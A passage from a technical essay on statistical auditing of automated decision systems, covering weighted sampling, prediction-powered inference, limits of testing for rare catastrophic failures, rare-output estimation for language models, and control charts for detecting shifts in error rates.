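where yᵢ is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this estimator in 1952. It is correct on average because each decision contributes yᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ, which averages out to yᵢ. It also works without strata, when every decision has its own chance of selection.

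When the weights are very large, an estimate that is correct on average can still be far from the true rate in almost every single audit. With 1,900 high-risk reviews and 100 low-risk ones, each low-risk review represents 9,800 decisions. About 90% of such samples contain no low-risk error and give an estimate of around 0.2%. One low-risk error raises the estimate to about 1.2%, four times the true rate of 0.298%.

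The Neyman sample has a milder form of this problem. It contains only 1.7 low-risk errors on average, and none 19% of the time. If reviewers find 32 high-risk errors and no low-risk ones, the textbook 95% interval runs from 0.13% to 0.26% and excludes the true rate. The auditor can get a safer upper bound by calculating an exact 97.5% bound for each stratum and applying the Bonferroni argument. The bounds are 13.6% for the high-risk stratum and 0.22% for the low-risk stratum, so the overall error rate is at most 0.02 × 13.6% + 0.98 × 0.22%, or about 0.49%, with at least 95% confidence.

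### Why every group needs a minimum sampling rate

Neyman's formula assigns no reviews to a stratum that the auditor believes is free of errors, so if that belief is wrong, the auditor won't find out. A minimum sampling rate prevents this. It also limits the weights, because if every decision has at least a one-in-1,000 chance of selection, no sampled error can count as more than 1,000 errors.

Recent methods include this protection in different ways. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* sets a minimum probability of human review for every case. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* favors groups with many unreviewed records and uncertain error rates, but combines this with sampling in proportion to the number of unreviewed records in each group.

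Such a mixture can make the estimate much more precise while still finding many errors. Suppose an agency allocates half of its 2,000 reviews proportionally and sends 95% of the other half to high-risk cases, as in the 1,900–100 split. It then reviews 970 high-risk and 1,030 low-risk cases. The standard error falls from 0.310 to 0.098 percentage points, and the team still finds about 98 errors, 16 times as many as in a simple random sample.

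An agency that reviews only flagged cases cannot estimate its overall error rate. In the example, 980 of the 2,980 errors a day are in the low-risk stratum. If the agency reviewed all 20,000 high-risk decisions, it could correct the other 2,000 errors, but it would know only that the overall error rate was between 0.2% and 98.2%. If a software fault then doubled the low-risk error rate, the results for flagged cases would not change.

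Weighting cannot correct a sample if some items had no chance of being selected, because it would require dividing by a selection probability of zero. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, notes that online platforms often produce such samples by scoring every item and sending only the riskiest to human moderators.

### Catching errors or measuring them

Tax authorities face this conflict on a large scale. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs operational audits, which target returns that look likely to understate the tax owed. It also runs research audits on a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers, and the research sample has been shrinking.

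Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They used research audits from 2006 to 2014, for which the correct tax was already known, and treated them as the whole population. Each year, a selection method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and then estimated the average underreporting across all of them. Results arrived a year late, as they usually do in practice, so the first two years' selections were random. They repeated the experiment on 20 random subsets of the data.

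Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works in four steps:

1. A model predicts the underreported tax on each return.
2. The method groups returns with similar predictions into strata.
3. It repeatedly picks a stratum at random, favoring those with higher predicted amounts, and then picks a return from that stratum with equal chances.
4. It estimates the average by inverse-probability weighting.

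One setting controls how strongly the method favors risky returns, and another sets a minimum chance of selection for each stratum. The table compares a version of the method with several alternatives. Bias is how far the estimate was from the truth on average, and spread is the standard deviation of its percentage error.

| Selection and estimate | Underreported tax found | Audits that changed the tax by less than $200 | Bias | Spread |
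|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predictions only, model's estimate | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| 10% random, model's estimate | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from those cases only | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

Choosing only the returns with the highest predictions found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection, but the model's estimate for the whole population was off by 16% on average. Adaptive Bin Sampling found nearly as much tax, and its estimate had no systematic error, though it was less precise than one from random selection. Henderson and colleagues describe the estimate's variance as 1.7 times that of random selection, but this is the ratio of the standard deviations (24.5 to 14.7). The variance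 was about 2.8 times as large, so the 600 audits gave an estimate only about as precise as 216 random audits would.

The figures also give a reason not to insist on unbiased estimates. With 10% random audits and a model's estimate, the typical error is about 10%, counting both bias and spread, compared with 15% for fully random selection and 25% for Adaptive Bin Sampling. Henderson and colleagues still consider such model-based estimates unacceptable for many public uses because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. They could measure the bias only because they already knew the right answer for every return. An agency would not, and its bias could persist from year to year, whereas random errors tend to average out.

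The experiment's conditions also favored the method that selected only the returns with the highest predictions. The model learned from two years of random audits, and its predictions were poor enough that it kept selecting a varied set of returns. The researchers warn that this accidental variety might not be enough in a larger population.

### Adding a machine score for every case

The scores can improve the estimate itself as well as the choice of cases. Suppose an AI tool assigns every decision a probability fᵢ of being wrong, and people review a simple random sample. The difference estimator, which comes from survey statistics, is

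estimate = average of fᵢ over all decisions + average of (yᵢ − fᵢ) over the reviewed decisions

Suppose the scores average 0.50% over a million decisions. In a sample of 2,000, they average 0.52%, but reviewers find six errors, or 0.30%. The scores overstate the sample's error rate by 0.22 percentage points, so the estimate for all million decisions is 0.50% − 0.22% = 0.28%. This is slightly below 0.30% because the average score was higher in the sample than across all the decisions.

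Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this estimator with machine learning predictions and adds confidence intervals. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating decision policies, explains that the scores on all cases make the estimate more efficient, while the reviewed cases correct its bias. When the frame is much larger than the sample, the variance is roughly Var(yᵢ − fᵢ)/n instead of Var(yᵢ)/n, so the method helps only if the scores track the actual errors.

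As with the AI predictions in financial audits, a bad score does not bias the result but does add noise. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) tested a related method that estimates averages for particular kinds of cases, using 500 labeled cases and 10,000 unlabeled ones. When the predictor was worthless, relying on it fully made the 95% intervals 63% wider than ignoring it, and coverage was 92.8% instead of 94.0%. Multiplying the scores by a factor learned from the data again fixes this. For the worthless predictor, the factor shrank almost to zero, and the intervals were about as narrow as they were without the predictor.

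This protection holds only if the auditor selects cases at random with known probabilities and the reviewers judge them correctly. The sample must also contain enough errors for the usual margin of error to be valid, and the tool must not have been trained on the cases that the auditor uses to correct it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing those cases makes the tool look more accurate than it is and the confidence intervals too narrow.

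Active sampling uses the scores for both purposes. In the method that Zrnic and Candès (2024) proposed in *Active Statistical Inference*, each decision has its own chance πᵢ of human review, and the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ ( fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ ), summed over all decisions

where ξᵢ is 1 if people review decision i and 0 if they do not. If every decision has the same chance of review, this is the prediction-powered estimate. If every fᵢ is zero, it is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. The best choice is to make πᵢ proportional to the typical size of the score's error on such cases, which is the same idea as Neyman allocation applied to individual decisions. In their experiments on survey, census and protein data, Zrnic and Candès saved up to about 80% of the labels that classical methods required.

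Active sampling can lose precision when the model is confident and wrong. Such a case has a small chance of review, so if it is selected, its error gets a very large weight. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) demonstrated this in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* by estimating a presidential candidate's approval rate from survey data with a poorly trained model. Active sampling gave less precise estimates than uniform sampling, although its intervals still achieved their intended 90% coverage. They then mixed the two sampling rules in a proportion chosen to minimize the estimated variance, and the mixture performed better than either rule alone.

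### Gains from sampling and gains from estimation

Using a score both to stratify the sample and to correct the estimate does not necessarily improve precision over using it for just one of these. In the example with two strata, an auditor could draw a simple random sample and apply the difference estimator with scores of 10% and 0.1%. The standard error would be 0.118 percentage points, the same as for proportional allocation without the correction. Combining the two methods would still give 0.118, because the strata already contain all the information in the scores.

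Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found much the same with real data. They used three datasets of human preferences between AI responses, with 648 to 2,870 items each, and 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems, which people had checked against the cited evidence. Every item already had a human judgment, so the researchers could hide the judgments, reveal a quarter of them through sampling, and compare each estimate with the true value. They measured mean squared error, the average squared difference between the two.

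In eight comparisons on the preference data, sorting items into ten strata by score and sampling proportionally reduced this error by 7% to 38%. Using the scores to correct the estimate instead of to form strata reduced it by 5% to 38%. After stratification, even the best fixed linear correction removed only another 1.00% to 5.27%. This range also covers the results for the 19 question-answering systems.

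Unequal allocation had much larger effects in both directions. Liu and colleagues applied Neyman's rule with variances predicted from the scores. Across the 19 question-answering systems, the change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase, with improvements for 13. In the worst case, only 77% of the answers in the top stratum were supported, but the scores implied that nearly all were, so the rule cut that stratum's reviews from 25 to five.

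Spending part of the budget on a pilot sample to learn better allocations was also risky. The best version averaged the learned allocation with the one based on scores alone, and had lower error than the score-based allocation for 17 of the 19 systems. But its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88.1% to 93.5% of the time. The researchers also adapted the mixed rule of Li and colleagues to these data. It beat uniform sampling for 18 systems but beat simple proportional stratification for only four. They therefore recommend starting with proportional sampling from five to ten score strata and no further correction.

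Choi and colleagues reached a similar result with 8,000 exam questions that GPT-5.5 had answered, 80.5% of them correctly. They formed strata from the model's stated confidence and simulated 5,000 audits of 200 answers each. The typical error was 2.46 percentage points with proportional allocation and 2.41 with ideal Neyman allocation, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Giving every stratum the same number of reviews raised the error to 4.56 points, because most answers were in a few large strata, which then received too few reviews.

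The anytime-valid method with a minimum chance of human review uses scores for both sampling and estimation. On one of the same preference datasets, it needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method, which also used scores for both.

Proportional allocation is a less obvious choice when errors are rare, since nearly all the variation may then come from a few risky groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform that estimates every day the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score, plus a small constant so that low-scoring items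 can still be selected. An AI model, which is checked against human reviewers, judges the selected items. The risk score affects only the selection, so the entire gain comes from sampling.

In three policy areas at Pinterest, sampling items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score produced 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high a share of violating items as sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps its violation rates confidential, so the evidence on precision comes from a simulation with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations. With 10,000 draws, multiplying by the score made the 95% interval about 46% narrower. Sampling by views alone would need more than three times as many reviews to match that. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few violations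 with low scores received very large weights.

Dobi and colleagues also made the simulated score worse at separating violations from other content. Moderate degradation widened the intervals by 27% and severe degradation widened them by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate. Therefore, when Pinterest replaces the scoring model, it samples with both the old and new versions and checks that the two estimates agree within their margins of error.

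## Why random samples miss rare catastrophic failures

Oversampling cases with high risk scores helps only if the failures that matter have high scores. A catastrophic failure that nobody foresaw may have an ordinary score, and then an auditor can find it only by chance.

Suppose a system makes 10 million decisions in ten days and ten of them are disastrous, such as refusals of care that lead to a death. A team reviews 5,000 decisions at random, which takes twenty days at 250 a day. Each disastrous decision has a 0.05% chance of entering the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is

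1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰ = 0.5%

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten failures, the team would have to review a share f of the stream such that (1 − f)¹⁰ = 0.05. This gives f ≈ 26%, or about 2.6 million decisions, which would take the team 28 years.

| Disastrous decisions among 10 million | Chance that 5,000 reviews find at least one | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 9.5 million |
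| 10 | 0.5% | 2.6 million |
| 100 | 4.9% | 295,000 |
| 1,000 | 39% | 30,000 |
| 6,000 | 95% | 5,000 |

By the rule of three, a sample of 5,000 with no disastrous decisions is compatible with up to about 6,000 of them in this stream of 10 million. Such a sample also barely helps distinguish ten disasters from none, since it would occur 99.5% of the time if there were ten and always if there were none. If the sample does contain a disaster, that case represents 2,000 decisions, so the audit's estimate of the number of disasters is either zero or at least 2,000.

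Running the audit longer doesn't help much. If one decision in a million is disastrous, a team reviewing 250 a day will wait an average of 4,000 days to see its first one. A system that makes a million decisions a day will have made about 4,000 disastrous ones by then.

### Four reasons for missing a disaster

Some faults are too rare for any practical sample to catch. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

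A sample can also estimate the error rate well but total harm badly if a few cases cause most of the harm. Suppose 1% of the 10 million decisions are late payments that do $50 of harm each, and the ten disasters do $1 million of harm each. The total harm is $15 million, two-thirds of it from the disasters. A typical sample of 5,000 contains 50 late payments and no disasters, so the estimate is $5 million, with a 95% interval from about $3.6 million to $6.4 million. One sample in 200 includes a disaster, which raises the estimate to about $2 billion.

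Aviation sets separate targets for failures of different severity. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion flight hours.

Errors with a shared cause can be absent for years and then occur all at once. Suppose a program rejects every application dated February 29. An auditor who reviewed every decision from the three years before a leap year would find none of these errors. A random sample of 5,000 decisions from all four years would probably include about three of them, but by then the program would have rejected a whole day's applicants.

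Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that shows how much clustering weakens a clean record. If x is the overall failure rate and λ is the chance that another failure follows a failure, the probability of n consecutive successes is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

When failures are independent, λ equals x and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance that 299 consecutive decisions are all correct is then 5%. This chance rises to 73% if λ is 90%, and to 99% if λ is 100%, in which case 299 clean results provide no more evidence than one. Drawing cases at random from a finished log avoids this problem for the period the log covers, but not for predictions about later periods.

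An audit can also miss a catastrophic failure that is in the sample if nobody told the reviewers to look for it. For example, a benefits system might calculate every payment correctly but send a claimant's new address to an abusive former partner. A reviewer who checks only eligibility and amounts would mark that decision correct.

Statisticians can estimate how often new kinds of failure will appear, as long as reviewers recognize them as failures. The Good–Turing estimator does this by dividing the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of cases reviewed. If reviewers check 5,000 cases and find 50 such types, the chance that the next case shows a new type is about 1%.

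*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session will reveal a new type of failure. The bound stays valid however often the tester looks. In a trial on about 5,000 sessions in which AI agents wrote software, with 538 types of failure, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that this chance was below 10%. That is still a high chance, and the bound doesn't cover how harmful the new type might be. An AI judge looked for failures only in sessions with low success scores, so failures hidden in apparently successful sessions weren't counted.

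### The argument that testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Engineers who certify aircraft software have faced the same problem for decades. Critical systems often needed a failure probability of around one in a billion for a flight of up to ten hours. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could show that a program meets such a requirement.

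Their basic argument treats the program as a black box, meaning that testers feed it realistic inputs and observe only whether it fails. It also assumes that each input has the same chance p of causing a failure, independently of the others. If the program handles K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ ≈ 1 − e^(−pKt)

A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second processes 360,000 in ten hours. To keep the chance of a failure in those ten hours at one in a billion, the chance of failure on each input must be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Such a program fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

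Repairing bugs during testing does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli examined an experimental program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of

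t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, it has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving another billion.

They also identified limits in other evidence that might fill the gap. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous uses, the same kind of reasoning gives it only an 11-in-12 chance of succeeding again. Running several independently written programs together helps less than one might hope, because some inputs are difficult for all of them. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality.

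The replies mostly challenge how widely the argument applies. Butler and Finelli themselves allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. This exception is relevant to benefits software, which an agency may be able to run on millions of old claims overnight. But someone still has to check whether each answer is right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later agreed, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible. They added that the reliability of the test oracle, the means of telling right answers from wrong ones, then becomes a more important source of doubt.

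Another reply is that a program may have no faults, and that clean tests can gradually support this claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calculates how confidence in it grows. In a simple version, an engineer believes that a program has a 50% chance of being faultless and that, if it is faulty, it fails on 0.1% of inputs. After 3,000 clean tests, the chance that it is faultless rises to 95% by Bayes' theorem. But if a faulty version would fail only once in a million inputs, the same tests raise the chance to just 50.1%. It is plausible that a short program that applies fixed rules has no faults, but this is hardly plausible for an AI model that reads free text.

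*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that unreliable software may still pass every test, because the test generator never produces the inputs that cause failures or because the oracle, which judges each result, overlooks them. A few early failures can therefore make a long run of later successes more convincing, because they show that the test results are not perfectly correlated.

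Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini also deny ever setting a fixed numerical limit. For automated decisions, whether measurement is practical depends on the failure rate the auditor wants to establish. Showing that fewer than one decision in 10,000 is disastrous requires about 30,000 reviews that find no disastrous decisions, which would take the team 120 days. Showing that fewer than one in a million is disastrous would take 33 years.

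### Making rare failures common in a test

Auditors who can run the system themselves have better options than waiting for failures. In importance sampling, the tester deliberately chooses inputs that are likely to cause failures, then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate from n tests is

(1/n) × Σ yᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

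where yᵢ is 1 if test i fails and 0 if it does not. This is inverse-probability weighting applied to inputs that the tester generates, not to a list of past decisions.

For example, suppose a benefits system fails on 10% of claims that involve work in two countries, and such claims make up one in 100,000. If it never fails on other claims, its overall failure rate is one in a million. A tester runs 1,000 claims, half of them from this group, and finds about 50 failures. Each failure is weighted by the group's share of all claims divided by its share of the test, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated failure rate is therefore 50 × 0.00002/1,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 14% of the estimate. Simple random sampling would need about 53 million claims to get the same standard error.

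The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the system also fails on every claim of another kind, which makes up one in 100,000 claims. The true failure rate is then eleven times as high, but there is a 99.5% chance that the 500 ordinary claims in the test include none of these failures. The tester would then still report a rate of about one in a million, with the same small standard error.

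Multilevel splitting needs less knowledge of where failures occur, but it requires a score that shows how close each run came to failing. The tester sets increasing levels L₁, L₂, … up to the failure threshold Lₘ and multiplies the chances of getting from each level to the next:

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ Lₘ | s ≥ Lₘ₋₁)

For a program that recommends drug doses, the score is the recommended dose and the threshold is a lethal dose. The tester runs 1,000 cases, keeps the 100 with the highest doses, and makes varied copies of them until there are 1,000 again. If a tenth of the cases reach the next level in each of six rounds, the estimated chance of a lethal dose is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Under ideal conditions, these 6,000 runs are as precise as about 18 million runs of plain sampling.

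Splitting works poorly when failures happen without near misses, because there are no intermediate cases to copy. A program that reads a decimal point as a comma may go from a safe dose to a lethal one in a single step. Littlewood and Strigini noted this problem for software in general, which fails because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than a gradual increase in stress.

### Rare outputs of language models

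Researchers have recently applied these methods to language models, which they can run repeatedly at low cost. Even tiny failure rates matter when a model handles many messages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behavior that occurs once in a million messages would occur 2,500 times a day.

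In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often three very small models would produce a particular next word or word fragment when given random text. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text to establish the true rates, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then compared estimation methods limited to 65,536 runs each. Plain random sampling almost never produced the event. Importance sampling did best, and extrapolating from the model's internal activity did less well but still beat plain sampling.

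Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero when it finds no failing inputs, which often happens for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried to avoid this by applying multilevel splitting to the internal activity of three language models. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the best extrapolation method in two models and nearly tied in the third. The extrapolation method tended to overestimate, so it could do better when they penalized underestimates much more heavily. An auditor of catastrophic risks might reasonably prefer it for that reason.

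Other researchers estimate how often a model fails on one fixed prompt, since the same prompt can produce different responses. The method of Liu, Didier and colleagues adapts splitting to this problem:

1. The model begins many responses, each with an equal share of the total weight.
2. At intervals, the researchers group the unfinished responses by signs that they may end in failure.
3. They copy responses in sparsely filled groups and drop some in crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same.
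4. When the responses are finished, the combined weight of those that fail is the estimated failure rate.

The estimate is correct on average no matter how the researchers form the groups. Poor grouping makes it less precise, and a single run can still produce an estimate of zero.

The largest reported gains in efficiency come from *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), which tested an importance sampling method on more than 300 events with known probabilities. For one family of events, with rates between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the work of preparing it. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of estimates from the smaller of the paper's two models were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. This is accurate enough to distinguish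 one in a billion from one in a million, but not to show that an update has halved the rate.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, achieved smaller errors for more common failures. One of their tests asks a model to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through its running time. The model typically made no mistakes in 2,000 attempts, which gave only an upper limit on the failure rate. With about 1,000 checked responses and some unchecked ones, their method could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000. Measuring such rates directly can take hundreds of thousands of responses. Of the method's 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

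Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast what will happen when a model receives many more prompts than its developer has tested. For each test prompt, they measure the probability e that a response shows the unwanted behavior, which may be small but not zero even if the behavior has never appeared. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln e), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

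ln(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line predicts the highest failure probability among the prompts in a larger set. In extrapolations from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. The largest extrapolation tested was a thousandfold, so a forecast for billions of prompts would have to assume that the line stays straight well beyond that.

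### What these methods cannot find

All of these methods require a system that the auditor can run again. Auditors can often rerun a language model or a benefits calculator, but they can't rerun a decision that depended on a live database or on what a caseworker did next. The results show how the system behaves in tests and don't measure how many of last month's decisions were wrong. A rerun also can't reveal false data in a claimant's file.

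The auditor also has to define the failure in advance, usually precisely enough for a computer to recognize it. Wu and Hilton's target was a single word or fragment, and the password test uses a simple rule to spot bad code. Nobody had thought that the benefits system might reveal a claimant's address, so no such rule would have caught that failure.

Finally, estimating a failure rate for real use requires a realistic distribution of inputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, but attackers adapt and ordinary users find new uses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reuses real inputs, analyzing about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models will misbehave. It leaves out conversations with attached files and those of users who did not allow their data to be used, so its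 rates may not apply to those conversations. Even if a particular failure never appeared in 1.3 million conversations, the upper bound on its rate would be about 2.3 in a million.

### Reports, appeals and targeted search

A disastrous decision is much more likely to be noticed by the people it harms than to appear in a random sample. If each of the ten disasters among 10 million decisions has a 30% chance of leading to a report, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 97%. Even if each has only a 1% chance, the chance of at least one report is nearly 10%, about twenty times the chance that 5,000 random reviews would find a disaster. A team that received 10,000 complaints could read them all in 40 days.

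Like the Medicare Advantage appeals, such reports give only a minimum failure rate, because many failures may go unreported. Some victims die, some don't know that a program made the decision, and some have no practical way to appeal. An increase in reports may also result from news coverage rather than more failures.

In a targeted search, testers look for failures before anyone is harmed. They try unusual inputs or use software to find inputs that make the system fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues warn that such a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss others by searching the wrong inputs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues point out that finding an input that causes a failure does not show how often the failure occurs. Wu and Hilton note that testers can estimate a failure rate from a search method if they can calculate the importance sampling weights, which requires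 knowing how likely each input is in real use.

When failures share a cause, finding one through a report or search can help reviewers find the others. If the program refused a claim because it misread a form from one hospital, the agency can search its log for every claim with that form. Reviewers can check all of these claims if there are few, or a random sample if there are many, to find the error rate for that group. The agency can also correct the other mistaken refusals without waiting for patients to complain.

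## Error rates that change over time

A system's error rate can rise suddenly when a developer updates it, a legislature changes a rule, or a new kind of applicant arrives. An average over a long period can hide such a change. If a system has an error rate of 0.5% for 51 weeks and 5% for one week, its annual rate is 0.59%. An annual audit of 1,000 decisions would find about six errors instead of five, a difference nobody would notice. At a million decisions a day, the bad week adds 315,000 wrong decisions. A monthly average would rise to about 1.6%, but the auditor would see it only after the wrong decisions had been made.

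An error rate can change abruptly (a sudden shift) or gradually (drift), even if the software stays the same. Suppose a program gets 6% of self-employed applicants wrong and 0.2% of everyone else. If the self-employed share of applicants rises from 5% to 30%, the overall error rate rises from 0.5% to 1.9%.

The detection delay is the time between a change in the error rate and the alarm. Confidence sequences are poorly suited to keeping this delay short because they use a running average, in which a long good record outweighs a few bad days.

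### The p-chart

Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced control charts in the 1920s to detect changes in manufacturing. The p-chart is the version for a share of defective items:

1. The auditor estimates the normal error rate, p₀, from a period when the system worked acceptably.
2. Each day, reviewers check n randomly chosen decisions and plot the share that are wrong.
3. The auditor raises an alarm if that share is above p₀ + 3√( p₀(1 − p₀)/n ).

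Suppose our team uses 100 of its 250 daily reviews to monitor a stream of a million decisions a day with a normal error rate of 0.5%. The limit is 2.6%, so three errors in a day trigger an alarm. Even if nothing has changed, each day has a 1.4% chance of producing three or more errors, which means a false alarm about every 70 days. (If daily results followed a bell curve, a limit of three standard errors would give one about every two years, but small counts are skewed.)

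If the error rate jumps to 2%, each day has a 32% chance of triggering the alarm. The average delay is therefore 1/0.32, or 3.1 days. The fault adds 15,000 wrong decisions a day, so about 46,000 accumulate before the alarm. The delay is longer than a week in about one case in 15.

The table shows the effects of raising the alarm limit and doubling the sample.

| Reviews a day | Errors that trigger an alarm | Days between false alarms | Delay after a jump to 2% | Extra wrong decisions | Delay after a jump to 1% |
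|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 71 | 3.1 days | 46,000 | 13 days |
| 100 | 4 | 598 | 7.1 days | 106,000 | 54 days |
| 200 | 4 | 54 | 1.8 days | 26,000 | 7 days |
| 200 | 5 | 282 | 2.7 days | 40,000 | 19 days |

With 200 reviews, the auditor can cut the delay by more than 40% in exchange for slightly more false alarms, or cut false alarms by three-quarters and still detect the jump a little sooner.

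A small jump in the error rate can cause more wrong decisions than a large one because it takes longer to detect. With 100 reviews and a limit of three, a jump to 1% adds only 5,000 wrong decisions a day, but about 63,000 accumulate before the alarm. All these figures assume that reviewers finish each day's sample the same day. If they run a week behind, the delay adds another 105,000 wrong decisions after a jump to 2%.

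### The CUSUM chart

The p-chart ignores earlier days, so a week with two errors every day would never trigger an alarm set at three. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954 to combine such evidence. Each day the auditor adds the number of errors found, xₜ, to a running total and subtracts an allowance k, but never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

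The total triggers an alarm when it reaches a limit h. The auditor sets k between the number of errors expected on a normal day and the number expected on a bad day. In our example these are 0.5 and 2, so k = 1 is a convenient choice. If reviewers find 2, 1, 2, 2 and 2 errors on successive days, the total starts at zero and becomes 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. With h = 4, the alarm occurs on the fifth day.

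This rule gives a false alarm about every 654 days, compared with 598 for the p-chart with a limit of four. But with the same 100 reviews a day, it detects a jump to 2% in 4.5 days on average instead of 7.1, and a jump to 1% in 24 days instead of 54. The p-chart reacts faster to a severe fault if the auditor tolerates frequent false alarms, so some auditors run both charts, although this produces more false alarms than running either one alone.

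The last day on which the total was zero also gives a rough estimate of when the fault began.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Harold Dodge, who had helped to develop batch plans, published a plan in 1943 for production that has no natural batches. Control charts only raise alarms, but his plan also has inspectors correct errors as they find them:

1. Inspectors check every item until they have found i good ones in a row.
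2. They then check only a random fraction f of the items.
3. When they find a defect, they return to checking every item until they have again found i good ones in a row.

If a constant share p of items is defective, the average share that inspectors check is

f / ( f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ )

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, with f = 10% and i = 100. The plan requires about 155 reviews a day at an error rate of 0.5% and about 456 at 2%. The extra reviews remove enough errors to keep the average error rate after review from exceeding 1.1%, whatever constant rate the system produces.

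That limit can fail if the error rate changes over time. In the worst case, every decision is right during full review and wrong during sampling. On average, nine wrong decisions then get through in each cycle of 110, an error rate of 8.2%. Auditors should therefore be cautious about the limit when errors come in bursts.

The plan is also impractical for a stream of a million decisions a day. During full review, the system could release decisions only as fast as people checked them, which is 250 a day. The plan is more useful for a smaller stream of serious decisions, such as accusations of fraud.

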